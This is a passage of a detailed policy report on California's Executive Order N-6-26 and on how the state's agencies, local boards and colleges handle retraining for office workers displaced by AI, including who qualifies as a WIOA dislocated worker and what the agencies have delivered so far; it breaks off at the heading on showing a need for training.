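# Retraining for office workers displaced by AI under California's Executive Order N-6-26

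## The order, the four office occupations and the agencies that run retraining

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26 on May 21, 2026, instructing California's state agencies to prepare for job losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Among other tasks, agencies must review the state's job training programs, write a guide for the local bodies that spend federal training money, and recommend better ways to connect unemployed workers with training. The signed text (California Governor's Office, *Executive Order N-6-26*) has fourteen numbered paragraphs, most of them on other subjects, such as severance pay, layoff notices, employee ownership, and a public dashboard of unemployment claims. The order does not appropriate any money or create any courses.

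Newsom signed the order the day after Meta, the owner of Facebook, laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce according to SiliconANGLE's *California to explore possible subsidies for companies that don't replace workers* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI in a memo to staff after the cuts, and Cisco and Block had recently given the same explanation for thousands of layoffs, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet that covers California government. In February, a group of labor leaders had pledged not to support a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 unless he took steps to protect workers from AI. Union leader Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation welcomed the order but told CalMatters that "it's not enough to just study the issue."

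Gonzalez had a point about the order's legal force. An executive order of this kind binds the agencies that answer to the governor, and its closing clause rules out any right or benefit that a person could enforce against the state. A laid-off marketing assistant cannot use it to sue for a training place or to sue an agency that finishes its review late.

### Where the list of four occupations comes from

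Readers of the first news reports could easily have concluded instead that the order was for workers in customer support, marketing, sales and programming (the four office occupations). SFist, a San Francisco news site, cited the New York Times in reporting that the order calls for broader training programs focused on occupations exposed to automation, including customer service, software development, marketing and sales. SiliconANGLE, which covers the technology business, ran a nearly identical list the same day without crediting a source, and described these jobs as among those that forecasters expect AI to hit hardest. The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive order to protect workers* shortened this to retraining "focused on office workers."

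The signed text names none of the four occupations and refers only to "occupations exposed to AI" in its paragraph on training. The press release, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), names no office occupation either. The list therefore came from press coverage and can be traced back only to the Times, since neither SFist nor SiliconANGLE identifies a document or an official behind it. Reporters clearly used more than the order itself, because SFist mentions "universal basic capital," the idea of giving every resident a stake in stocks or public funds, and that phrase is in the release but not in the signed text. Perhaps an official offered the four occupations as examples in a briefing, or a reporter took them from forecasts. In either case, no agency has been instructed to train these groups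 in particular.

The signed order calls for a review of existing retraining programs and a guide called the AI playbook, which the press described as expanded retraining. The state used similar language. The release lists "expanded workforce training" among the policies for the state to explore, and the playbook's stated purpose is "to expand dislocated worker strategies." Neither exploring a policy nor writing a guide is the same as paying for more places on courses. CalMatters' own page says the order calls for "the study of increased job training." The copy republished by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026), omits "the study of," so it says the order calls for increased job training. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026) was more accurate, reporting that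 agencies would study the effects of AI and recommend policies. SiliconANGLE described expanded programs but acknowledged later in its story that the order prescribes no direct action yet.

### Exposed, displaced, dislocated

The order does not define "exposed to AI," but the state has since supplied a working definition through the Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits. EDD and the California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California, publish a tracker that sorts unemployment claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's last job, meaning the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks of that occupation.

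*AI and the Labor Market*, from the California Employment Development Department, describes the tracker's two measures of exposure to AI. Potential exposure depends on whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could cut the time needed for an occupation's tasks by at least half. Observed exposure depends on how often people use one such model, Anthropic's Claude, for those tasks. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, so 0.5 means that AI could affect about half of them. The California Policy Lab calculates and ranks the scores, counting the top quarter as high exposure, the bottom quarter as low and the rest as moderate. An occupation needs a score of at least 0.49 to count as high on the potential measure but only 0.107 on the observed measure, so it can count as high on the latter when people use Claude for only around a tenth of its work.

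A high score need not mean a lost job. Suppose a programmer divides the week equally among ten tasks, and AI could halve the time that five of them take. The potential score is 0.5, just inside the high group, and AI could save a quarter of the week. An employer with four such programmers could keep all four and get more done, leave the next vacancy open, or lay one off. The score does not show which the employer would choose. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes the score as an indicator of "potential task-level impact, not a prediction of job loss."

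Of the four office occupations, customer support and programming are the clearest examples of high exposure to AI. EDD's own examples are customer service representatives and software developers, and the California Policy Lab adds computer programmers. Marketing and sales are not among the published examples. Marketing probably belongs, because the lab associates high exposure with writing and analysis. Sales is harder to place, because the lab puts in-person service work toward the low end, and "sales" covers both the assistant in a furniture store and the person who sells business software by email. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) caution in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* that Claude's users are disproportionately in technology occupations, which is a reason to discount the observed score for programming somewhat.

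An occupation's exposure to AI is distinct from the displacement of individual workers. A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job because the work is no longer needed, whatever the cause. The cause is usually hard to establish, and according to the California Policy Lab, no existing dataset can show definitively whether AI was behind a particular job loss. Counting displaced workers is difficult even regardless of cause, because unemployment claims miss people who find a new job quickly, people who never apply, the self-employed, and younger workers whose earnings record is too short to qualify for benefits.

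Federal training law has a term of its own, and it decides who may use certain funds. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) pays for most public job training of unemployed adults, and part of its money is for the "dislocated worker." The Virgin Islands Department of Labor's *WIOA Glossary of Terms* reproduces the statutory wording. Under the branch of the definition that fits most individual layoffs, the worker must meet these conditions:

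- The worker has lost a job through termination or layoff, or has received notice of it.
- The worker qualifies for unemployment benefits or has used them up. Someone with a real work history can also pass if low earnings or the type of employer stands in the way of benefits.
- The worker "is unlikely to return to a previous industry or occupation."

The employer's reason for the layoff doesn't matter, which helps office workers because they could rarely prove that AI caused it. The last condition can still exclude some of them. A customer support agent whose employer hands its chat desk to an AI system fails that condition if other companies nearby are hiring support agents and she will probably return to the same work. She is then not a dislocated worker under this branch, even though she is displaced in the ordinary sense. The federal definition can also cover someone who never had an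 employer. The Nebraska Department of Labor sorts the definition into categories, one of which covers displaced homemakers, who worked unpaid at home and have lost the family income they depended on.

The order's review of severance and other safety-net policies covers "displaced" workers, its AI playbook covers "dislocated" workers, and its recommendations on access to training cover "unemployed" workers. Most laid-off programmers would fall into all three groups, but the playbook might have little relevance to a laid-off support agent with good prospects in her old line of work.

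### What counts as retraining

People use "retraining" for at least three different things, and the order touches all of them.

Training for a new occupation typically serves people who have already lost a job. For example, a laid-off support agent might take a course, usually lasting several months, to qualify as a dental assistant. The order's review of existing programs mainly concerns this kind of training, because agencies must check whether programs direct people "towards growing industries and professions."

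Training by a current employer goes to people who still have a job. A company moving its sales staff onto new software might teach them to use it and claim part of the cost from the state. Federal law calls this incumbent worker training. The statute, as published on GovInfo, requires states to keep a list of eligible training providers and deals separately with providers of incumbent worker training, on-the-job training and training customized for an employer. In on-the-job training, the employer also does the teaching, but the trainee may be someone it has just hired after a layoff elsewhere. Employer training can reach workers in the four office occupations before a layoff, but the employer chooses who gets it and has little reason to train people it is about to let go.

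AI literacy training is short instruction in using AI tools. The California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes one example, AI-Ready California, as a way to build AI literacy across the state. It is a pilot for a micro-credential (a certificate for a small, defined set of skills). California also has agreements with NVIDIA, Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft to expand such courses in collaboration with the California State University and the community colleges. This training may be what a marketer needs to stay in marketing, but it does much less for someone whose occupation is shrinking, because knowing how to use a chatbot does not by itself qualify anyone for a different job.

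The order specifies only one use of WIOA money, which is AI literacy. EDD must give the local boards technical assistance on spending WIOA resources on "AI literacy-related programs." Agencies could therefore comply fully with the order and produce more short courses in AI tools without adding any places for programmers who want to become electricians.

### Who runs what

No single agency runs retraining in California. The Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) leads the state's part, under a secretary who is a member of the governor's cabinet. The agency's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) lists the seven departments, boards and panels that the secretary oversees, including the Employment Development Department (EDD). EDD passes federal training money to 45 local workforce development boards, which decide how to spend it in their areas. Colleges and other providers do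 the teaching.

| Body | Standing duty | Deals mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) | Coordinates labor and workforce policy; oversees EDD, the Workforce Development Board, the Employment Training Panel and the Department of Industrial Relations, among others | Other state agencies |
| Employment Development Department (EDD) | Pays unemployment benefits; passes federal training money to the local boards and guides them on who is eligible | Benefit claimants and local boards |
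| California Workforce Development Board | Helps the governor set workforce policy | The governor and the training system |
| Employment Training Panel | Reimburses employers for training workers, mostly people they already employ | Employers |
| Local boards (45) and their job centers | The boards decide how to spend federal training money locally; people apply at the job centers for job-search help and training | Job seekers and local employers |
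| Apprenticeship division, in the Department of Industrial Relations | Registers and oversees programs that combine paid work with instruction | Employers, unions and apprentices |
| Community colleges | Teach degree, certificate and short vocational courses | Students of all ages |
| University extension programs | Teach courses and certificates, largely to working adults | People changing or updating careers |
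| Jobs First Council | Works with the regions on their own economic plans and the industries they have chosen to build up | Regional leaders and state agencies |

Of the bodies listed in the table, the job center matters most to a laid-off office worker, along with the college or other provider that teaches her course. Most of the others affect her only indirectly. She will probably deal with the California Employment Development Department (EDD) over unemployment benefits, but she mostly won't see its role in training. EDD issues a technical guide that helps local areas set their eligibility rules for WIOA programs, and job center staff work from those rules. The Workforce Development Board affects her even less directly. It advises on policy, and the governor appoints all its members, who come from business, labor, education and the Legislature. The State of California's *California Workforce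 Development Board (CWDB)*, a directory page, still describes the board's duties under a 1998 federal law that WIOA has since replaced.

The governor has less direct control over these bodies the closer they are to teaching displaced workers, and the order's wording reflects this. It uses "shall" for LWDA and EDD, but colleges and universities "are requested to" act, partly because the University of California governs itself under the state constitution. The local boards fall in between. They depend on EDD for federal money, but local elected officials appoint them, and the order has EDD write the AI playbook "in partnership with" them.

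The order assigns most of its training work to LWDA, a small organization. In its December 2025 accountability report to the state's Department of Finance, LWDA said that a few executives and administrative staff held much of its critical program knowledge, and that it might not adjust quickly enough to new directives because of its size and range of duties. The remedies it listed included cross-training staff and a strategic plan that was nearly complete. Five months later, Newsom assigned it the training review and the recommendations on connecting unemployed workers with training, along with separate reviews of severance, layoff notices and collective bargaining.

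## What the order told agencies to change, and what they have delivered

Four of the order's fourteen paragraphs deal with training, and some demand much more than others. The signed text from the California Governor's Office requires LWDA to "submit" one set of recommendations to the governor but only to "review" existing programs, and it makes only requests of colleges. The table lists each training provision. The last column is an interpretation of the wording, because the order contains no test of compliance.

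| Provision | Who acts | Task | Deadline | Least that would comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 5, first sentence | LWDA, with the Jobs First Council, businesses, community colleges, unions and community groups | "Review" existing training programs | October 15, 2026 | Having looked at the programs and talked to the listed groups |
| Paragraph 5, second sentence | EDD, with the local boards | "Develop" the AI playbook | None of its own | A guide for local boards on dislocated workers from AI-exposed occupations |
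| Paragraph 5, second sentence | EDD | "Provide" local boards with technical assistance on using WIOA money for AI literacy | None of its own | A guidance memo or a webinar |
| Paragraph 3(d) | LWDA, with the Jobs First Council | "Submit" recommendations on connecting unemployed workers to training | 180 days | A memo to the governor |
| Paragraph 11 | Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) | "Engage in" education for businesses adopting AI, and with the Employment Training Panel | None | Some outreach to small firms and some contact with the panel |
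| Paragraph 12 | Colleges and universities | "Requested to" evaluate what they offer and expand it "where appropriate" | None | Nothing, strictly speaking |

### The training review and the AI playbook

Paragraph 5 matters most to displaced workers because it concerns the programs they would use. LWDA must review those programs to ensure they are "fit for purpose and targeted towards growing industries and professions."

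The order does not define "fit for purpose," so how LWDA rates a program will depend heavily on which purpose it has in mind. It could defend judging programs by how quickly they get people off unemployment benefits, or by whether they restore people's old earnings. Suppose most graduates of a pharmacy technician course find jobs within three months, at half of what a programmer used to earn. The course would do well on speed, but it would not restore a former programmer's earnings, though it might restore a former support agent's.

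The second test is especially awkward for office workers. Support, marketing, sales and programming jobs exist in nearly every industry, so an industry can grow while cutting them. A hospital chain might hire nurses and close its call center in the same year. The words "and professions" allow LWDA to look at occupations directly, but the first partner on its list is the Jobs First Council, which works from regional plans that identify industries.

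LWDA also has limited power to act on what it finds. Local boards decide how to spend their federal money and colleges decide what to teach, so if LWDA found that a course prepares people for a shrinking occupation, it could only advise them to change it. Paragraph 5 does not name a recipient for the review, although several of the order's other tasks require agencies to "provide" or "submit" their work to the governor. LWDA could therefore complete the review through meetings alone, without writing anything down.

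The order and the press release that the California Governor's Office issued with it describe the playbook differently. In the order, the playbook is a guide "to expand dislocated worker strategies for occupations exposed to AI," and the technical assistance goes to local boards. In the release, it is a playbook "to modernize job training programs" that will also update the state's target industries (LWDA's task in the order) and connect dislocated workers with training and technical assistance. EDD has to write something closer to a staff manual than to the program for workers that the release suggests, and the order does not require local boards to follow it.

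A manual could still do some good, especially by helping job center staff apply the federal definition, which requires them to judge whether a laid-off worker is unlikely to return to her old line of work. EDD could advise them on when a support agent or copywriter meets that condition, given what nearby employers are hiring for. That would cost very little and could open federal training money to people whom a cautious caseworker would turn away.

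### Recommendations, small businesses and colleges

Paragraph 3(d) is the most cautiously worded of the training provisions. It requires LWDA to recommend "options for improving efforts to connect unemployed workers to opportunities for training and upskilling." It names only one program, Workforce Pell, a federal grant for short job-training courses. The provision's wording implies that suitable training exists and that workers are failing to find it, which may be true of some. If the real shortage is of funded places, or of courses that lead to jobs paying close to a programmer's salary, better connections will do little.

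Paragraph 3 also requires LWDA to consider alternatives to classroom training. It must review temporary subsidized jobs and identify service placements, including through California Volunteers, for people in long-term unemployment. It must also plan how to enroll more employers in Work Share, which the order's preamble describes as underused. The program pays partial benefits to employees whose employer cuts their hours instead of laying them off. For a support team with half its former workload, Work Share could help more than a course because everyone stays employed.

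Paragraph 11 requires GO-Biz to help businesses adopt "opportunity AI." The law firm Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term. The state's small business office is to teach firms how to use the technology "while supporting workforce training and retention." The paragraph therefore promotes the technology whose effects the rest of the order prepares for, and relies on that phrase to reconcile the two aims. The Employment Training Panel appears only as a body for GO-Biz to engage with. The panel could in principle favor companies that move support or sales staff into other work before cutting jobs, but the order does not call for this.

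Colleges can satisfy paragraph 12 with work they have already done, because the request is to evaluate "existing measures" and expand them where appropriate. The California Community Colleges' *AI Workplan Accomplishments* (2026), dated the same month as the order, lists a first group of AI Fellows running 26 projects across the college system, a second group under way, and advisers on AI literacy and on routes into health care jobs. Most of this work develops the colleges' own staff. Paragraph 12 also requests more on-the-job training within academic programs, but for "recent graduates," which leaves out, for example, a marketer laid off at 45. University extension courses would suit her better. According to the order's preamble, the University of California's extension program serves more than 300,000 students a year, but paragraph 12 does not mention it.

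### Three dates and one gap

The order took effect on May 21, 2026, the day Newsom signed it, and its deadlines follow a sensible sequence on paper. LWDA, GO-Biz and the Department of Finance have 90 days to review the academic research on AI and jobs, which gives them until August 19, the date that the law firm Duane Morris also gives. LWDA then has until October 15, a date fixed in the order, to review the training programs. It has 180 days from the signing, until November 17, to recommend better ways of getting people into those programs.

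Read literally, the order sets no deadline for EDD's playbook. The phrase "No later than October 15, 2026" opens the first sentence of paragraph 5, which is about LWDA. The next sentence covers EDD and the playbook and gives no date. Two law firms, Akin Gump and Weintraub, list the playbook among the October 15 items, the latter in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI's Impact*. They are probably right about what the governor's staff intended, since the two tasks share a paragraph.

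Agencies face no formal penalty for missing the order's deadlines. Akin Gump told its clients that the order "does not have the force of law," which is a fair summary for employers, who have no duties under it. But the heads of LWDA and EDD answer to the governor, so in practice the firmness of the deadlines depends on how much he cares about them.

### The AI Workforce Blueprint

EDD met one of its deadlines early. It had to launch a dashboard on AI and unemployment claims by August 19, and Newsom announced the AI-Unemployment Tracker on June 25. The announcement, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Governor of California, 2026), also mentioned a grant that is closer to training than anything else EDD has done since the order.

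In June, the California Employment Development Department (EDD) awarded $749,938 to the California Workforce Association, a membership group for the local boards, to develop a statewide AI strategy for all 45 boards. The whole sum came from the U.S. Department of Labor, "with no non-federal funding sources," according to EDD's *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers*, which nonetheless describes the award as an investment by the state.

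The association calls its product the California AI Workforce Blueprint. According to the California Workforce Association's *Blueprint Design Team · Charter*, three local boards design it with the association and EDD on behalf of the other 42, which can contribute through monthly sessions. The charter gives these dates for the early work:

- August 12: the design team meets for the first time and agrees on the charter.
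- August 31 to September 4: the three boards hold their first local meetings to hear how AI is affecting their areas.
- September 8: the team meets in person at the association's Meeting of the Minds event to start designing from what it heard.

The California Workforce Association's *California AI Workforce Blueprint*, the form the three boards filled in to apply, sets out their terms. Each board receives a total of $50,000 in quarterly payments. In return, each board attends monthly meetings, shares local labor market data, checks in with EDD and LWDA every quarter, and hosts two community meetings with workers and employers, one to gather early ideas and one to vet a late draft. If the $150,000 comes out of the federal award, about $600,000 is left for the association's own work, the remaining meetings and the toolkit. Going by the association's description, none of the money pays for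 anyone to take a course.

The Blueprint is most likely a convenient project that the California Employment Development Department (EDD) is using to meet some or all of its playbook duty, but EDD does not seem to have said so. The charter describes the project as "anchored in" Executive Order N-6-26, the partners are the ones the order names, and the product is a guide for local boards. *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, published later, refers to the order, cites the tracker as EDD's response and then mentions the grant. However, the charter never uses the word "playbook," and the grant announcement mentions neither the order nor dislocated workers. EDD had also picked its grantee within five weeks of the signing, which is quick for a public agency, so it may have started planning the project before the order existed.

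Whether EDD is on time depends partly on whether the Blueprint is the playbook. The three boards' work "runs about 12 months," so with an August start it would finish in the summer of 2027. By October 15, the team was due to have held one round of local meetings and one design session, and the vetting of a late draft was planned for much later. If the Blueprint is the playbook and the October 15 deadline applied to it, EDD's own schedule made it miss the deadline, unless it issued an interim version. If the playbook is a separate document, EDD has publicized it little.

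The Blueprint's scope is also wider than the order's. On the application form, the association asks boards how AI is changing jobs in their area, how employers are using it, and how it changes the way boards deliver their own services. The finished Blueprint could therefore cover employers and AI tools for job center staff at length, with only a few pages on how to help a programmer who has been out of work for five months. The association also asks for project leads who are "optimistic about AI for workers." Wanting enthusiasts for a year of design meetings is understandable, but some people at the local meetings will have just lost a job, and an optimist may be slow to write down that a town's support jobs are not coming back. The association also judged applicants on their access to affected workers, which should help.

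### AI-Ready California

The state's other visible product is a short online course, which the California Labor & Workforce Development Agency announced in July in *California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program* (2026). The first 500 places went to people from the San Diego Community College District and to San Diego-area unemployment claimants in the federal Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment program. That program calls in selected people on benefits to check their eligibility and help with their job search. The announcement does not give the split between the two groups.

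SDSU Global Campus, San Diego State University's adult education arm, runs the course and describes it in *AI-Ready California*. The course begins with the basics of how AI systems work, followed by bias, privacy and responsible use. It then covers using AI to write resumes, prepare for interviews and find suitable jobs, and finally using it for writing and routine tasks at work. The course is self-paced and should take two to four hours. Learners who finish receive a micro-credential they can put on a resume or LinkedIn profile. The university had planned to charge a fee once the pilot ended, according to an earlier SDSU Global Campus post, but the course is now free and open to anyone, including people outside California.

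The same post lists a goal of about one million learners but only one cash contribution, $75,000 from the James Irvine Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit. Amazon Web Services provides computing and technical support, and Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning software, provides the platform.

The course is designed for beginners, including people who have never used a chatbot. That makes it a poor match for many workers in the four office occupations. A laid-off programmer has very likely used AI tools every day for a year or two, and a marketer may well have. A support agent whose employer didn't let staff use AI before replacing them with it might learn something, and the unit on job searches could save her time. Three hours of instruction will not qualify her for another occupation, and LWDA does not suggest that it will. The agency says the credential can "signal AI literacy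 to employers," but cites no employer that has asked for it.

It is also unclear whether the order led to the course, which may well have happened anyway. LWDA did not mention the order in its announcement, and the course came from a board that the California State University set up with industry. The order's only instruction on AI literacy is for EDD to help local boards use WIOA money for it, and neither LWDA nor the university lists WIOA among the course's sources of support.

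SDSU plans to study users' responses before it releases a second version. The state could learn more from EDD, which already holds benefit and wage records for the claimants who took the course and could compare how soon they and other claimants in the same San Diego program found work. An afternoon's course is likely to have a small effect at most, and a few hundred people would be too few to detect it. With a million learners, the comparison would be well worth making, especially if EDD offered the course first to randomly chosen claimants.

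### The reports that have not surfaced

Akin Gump expected agencies to report between August and November. As of early December 2026, no public version has turned up for any of these documents: the August research review, the October review of training programs, the AI playbook and the November recommendations on connecting unemployed workers to training. So nobody outside government can say what they recommend about training or whether they mention the four office occupations.

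This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the order sends the research review and the recommendations to the governor without requiring anyone to publish them. It does not require a written training review at all. LWDA may have delivered everything on time to the governor's office, which chose to keep it private, or may have posted a report online that few people have noticed. It may also be late. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) came out on November 18, the day after the 180-day deadline, but its title is about safety standards and oversight.

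The California Workforce Development Board met on July 8, seven weeks after the signing, and its agenda offers a little more evidence. The order does not name the board, which is odd for a document about updating job training. The board's *Full Board Meeting Notice* (2026) lists updates on two San Joaquin regions, the budget, the list of eligible training providers and the board's email practices, but has no item on the order, the playbook or AI. LWDA had a slot for a general report and may have covered the subject there. Still, if LWDA was then reviewing every training program in the state, the board was the obvious body to consult, and the agenda set aside no time for that.

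The silence makes planning harder for the local boards, which have to decide their spending whether or not LWDA has finished. A board choosing between more AI literacy classes and more places on nursing courses, for example, does not know which of the two the state considers fit for purpose.

### Public consultation and the September bills

Under paragraph 14, agencies must incorporate the findings of Engaged California into all their tasks "to the extent practicable." Engaged California is the state's online forum for public deliberation, and its round on AI and work opened two weeks before the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, anyone could answer questions about AI in their work and propose government actions. In the second, a smaller group chosen to resemble the state's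 workforce discusses the proposals in live forums, and a final report follows.

According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the public phase closed on July 2, small-group discussions are under way, and a report will follow later in the year. Participants could have raised retraining, but no findings on it have appeared. The timing also makes paragraph 14 hard to follow. LWDA was supposed to finish its training review by mid-October, perhaps before the forums had reported, in which case the phrase "to the extent practicable" excuses it. Agencies could have read the raw answers from July onward, as a careful reviewer would have, but those answers come from people who chose to take part. The second phase is meant to correct for this self-selection, but its results are the most likely to arrive too late for the review.

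The Legislature worked faster than the agencies on one point. On September 30, the last day for acting on the year's bills, Newsom signed several bills on AI at work, including a ban on relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's summary of the package, lists only one training measure. It requires public colleges and universities to create AI training for their students, faculty and staff, so displaced workers benefit only if they enroll.

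Another of the bills may matter more for retraining, although it is about layoff notices. California's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (Cal-WARN) makes larger employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Senate Bill 951 now makes them disclose when AI or other automated technology caused it, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler. The notices go to the local boards as well as to the workers, so a board will be able to see which layoffs an employer attributes to AI while the people affected are still on the payroll, which is the best time to offer them help. The disclosure has two fairly serious limits. It is the employer's own account, and the bill didn't change the size thresholds, so a company that lays off six support agents will not have to file anything.

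Newsom signed the bill 48 days before LWDA's recommendations on updating the same act were due.

### Whether to study first

Unions had wanted more than study from the start, as Lorena Gonzalez's comment on the day of the order showed. Other labor criticism was about who gets consulted. Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, which represents state employees, welcomed the order but said that workers could not be "an afterthought" and needed "a real seat at the table" when AI tools arrive. The order requires LWDA to coordinate its training review with labor unions, but the Blueprint's design team consists of three local boards, the association and EDD. Unions can take part only as partners that a board may bring in.

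Michael Bernick, who once ran EDD and now practices employment law at Duane Morris, called the state's focus on study "the right approach." He told Axios' *How California is preparing for AI workforce disruption* that labor market data had not yet shown widespread job losses directly due to AI. "We just don't know," he said of its effects. The economist Till von Wachter, whose group built the tracker with EDD, made a similar argument when Newsom announced it, saying the tool "helps replace speculation with evidence."

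This caution is reasonable because training commits a person to a guess about which jobs will last. Someone who took a publicly funded coding course in 2021, when coding looked like the safest choice, entered an occupation that the state now counts as highly exposed to AI. If the state rushed money into new courses this year, it could repeat the mistake with jobs that look safe today.

California needs to know how many people AI is displacing, and from which occupations, before it can sensibly decide how much to spend on AI-specific retraining. But it can already find out whether its existing courses get laid-off people into decent jobs. Federal training money is available whatever caused the layoff, people have been taking these courses for years, and the state keeps records of what they earned afterward. LWDA could have started evaluating the courses in May. It is impossible to tell whether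 it did, because the order does not ask for results by program and the review has not appeared.

Delay also does more harm in training than in most areas of policy, because a college may need a year or more to plan and approve a new program, and students then need months to finish it. If layoffs in the four office occupations did rise sharply in 2027, a state that waited for conclusive data before designing courses would have graduates in 2029. Bernick's position is a reasonable argument against spending heavily yet, but a much weaker one against inexpensive preparation, such as issuing guidance on eligibility or listing the courses that already work. Gonzalez's complaint was a little premature on the day of the signing, when no deadline had passed. It is harder to rebut now that all three deadlines have passed and so little has been made public.

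### After January 2027

Newsom's term ends on January 4, 2027, before agencies will have delivered much more of this work. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), published by CalMatters, reported that the legislative session that ended in August was his last scheduled one. The order has no expiry date, and executive orders in California generally stay in force until a governor rescinds or replaces them. The next governor can therefore keep the order, rewrite it, or leave it in force without checking on agencies' progress.

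The change of governor will affect funding first. LWDA's recommendations on training were due seven weeks before Newsom leaves, and the new governor must send the Legislature a budget by January 10, within a week of taking office. To include any recommendation that needs state funds, the new governor would have to accept a proposal they did not request almost immediately. Otherwise it would have to wait for the budget revision in May.

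Some of the work should continue after Newsom leaves office. EDD has already awarded the federal money for the Blueprint, and the three boards have commitments that run into the summer of 2027. San Diego State doesn't need an order to keep offering its course. EDD must also summarize twice a year what businesses say about technology and their hiring decisions, through the end of 2027, almost a year after Newsom's term ends. LWDA's training review seems the most likely to stop. It has no named recipient and may not be put in writing, and the agency's secretary will serve a governor who may have other plans for job training.

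## How a laid-off office worker gets into training

While the agencies review programs and write guides, workers still get into publicly funded training the way they did before the order. A laid-off office worker claims unemployment benefits, visits a job center, shows that she is a dislocated worker and convinces a caseworker that she needs a course. She then chooses one from a state list, and the local board pays the school through a voucher. Boards set many of the details, so the same worker can get different answers in Long Beach and Stockton.

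### From the layoff notice to the job center

In a large layoff, help can start before the last day of work. The employer's Cal-WARN notice goes to the local board, whose staff then offer the workers information about unemployment benefits, job openings and training. Federal law calls this rapid response. *Beyond the WARN Notice*, a California Workforce Association toolkit for local boards, describes a case in Merced County. Staff there had noticed signs of financial stress at Foster Farms, a poultry company, and kept in touch with its human resources team. When the company filed its notice, they arranged a hiring event with a neighboring county and connected more than 500 workers with job-search services. Many boards do less. According to the association, 24 percent of the money for rapid response and layoff prevention went unspent in 2024–25.

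A support agent who loses her job alone, or with five colleagues, will probably get no visit and has to find the job center herself. She should file for unemployment benefits first, because the claim also counts as evidence when she applies for training. Filing may also settle the hardest question, which is whether she is unlikely to return to her old industry or occupation. EDD uses an automated system to identify claimants likely to use up their benefits, and sends them to the Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment program, which supplied some of the first learners for AI-Ready California. Under the California Workforce Development Board's *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Title I Eligibility Technical Assistance Guide* (2024), an appointment in that program is enough to show that she is unlikely to return.

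At the job center she fills in a WIOA application, often on CalJOBS, the state's job search website. Staff check her age and her right to work in the United States, and they ask most men born since 1960 for proof of draft registration. She can use the center's computers and job listings without these checks, which apply only to training and individual help from staff. CalJOBS closes an application after 90 days if nothing further happens.

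Eligibility does not guarantee a course. WIOA is not an entitlement, so a board does not have to serve eligible applicants once its money runs out. A worker who qualifies in May, near the end of the program year, may find that the board has already spent its training budget.

### Proving dislocated-worker status

The guide lists five categories of dislocated worker. Two of them, displaced homemakers and military spouses, rarely apply to workers in the four office occupations. The table shows the other three and the two WIOA programs open to people who are not dislocated workers.

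| Way in | What the applicant must show | Whether the cause of the job loss matters |
|---|---|---|
| General dislocation | A layoff or a layoff notice; an unemployment claim or enough work history; little prospect of returning to the old industry or occupation | No, as long as the reason does not discredit the worker |
| Closure or substantial layoff | A job lost in one of these, or an employer's announcement that the workplace will close within 180 days | Only that the closure or layoff ended the job |
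| Self-employment | Former self-employment and present unemployment | Yes: general economic conditions in the community, or a natural disaster |
| Adult program | Age 18 or over and the general checks | No |
| Out-of-school youth program | Age 16 to 24, not in school, and a barrier such as homelessness or a disability | No |

An office worker can get into training most easily if she lost her job in a closure or substantial layoff, because her eligibility then doesn't depend on whether she could return to her old occupation. Boards can define "substantial" themselves, but the guide suggests California's threshold for layoff notices, 50 or more workers within 30 days. Under that threshold, a support agent laid off with 60 colleagues could get into training more easily than one with the same experience and prospects who was laid off with six.

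The agent from the smaller layoff has to show that she is "unlikely to return." Neither WIOA nor the federal regulations define this phrase, so each board can write its own definition. The guide suggests several kinds of evidence, including rejection letters, a shortage of openings on CalJOBS, missing skills, and the occupation's inclusion on a state or local list of declining occupations. Boards may also consider family or financial circumstances. EDD's labor market division produces the state's lists, so EDD could settle many of these cases by adding an occupation to them, regardless of what it puts in the AI playbook.

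None of the five ways into training requires proof that AI caused the layoff. The disclosure that Senate Bill 951 adds to layoff notices may help a board plan, but a worker does not need it to qualify. Rapid Reskill grants, a new federal program whose purpose refers to AI, do not require such proof either. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) describes these grants, which the department announced in June for dislocated workers anywhere in the country. The department counts AI-driven economic transformation as the event that justifies the grants, so applicants do not have to document a particular layoff, and the people they train can have lost their jobs for any reason.

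Federal law has taken the opposite approach for workers displaced by foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an employer, a union, a job center or a group of three workers must petition the Department of Labor, which decides whether trade caused the job losses. The department stopped certifying new groups in 2022. A similar test for AI would exclude most displaced office workers.

### Showing a need for training

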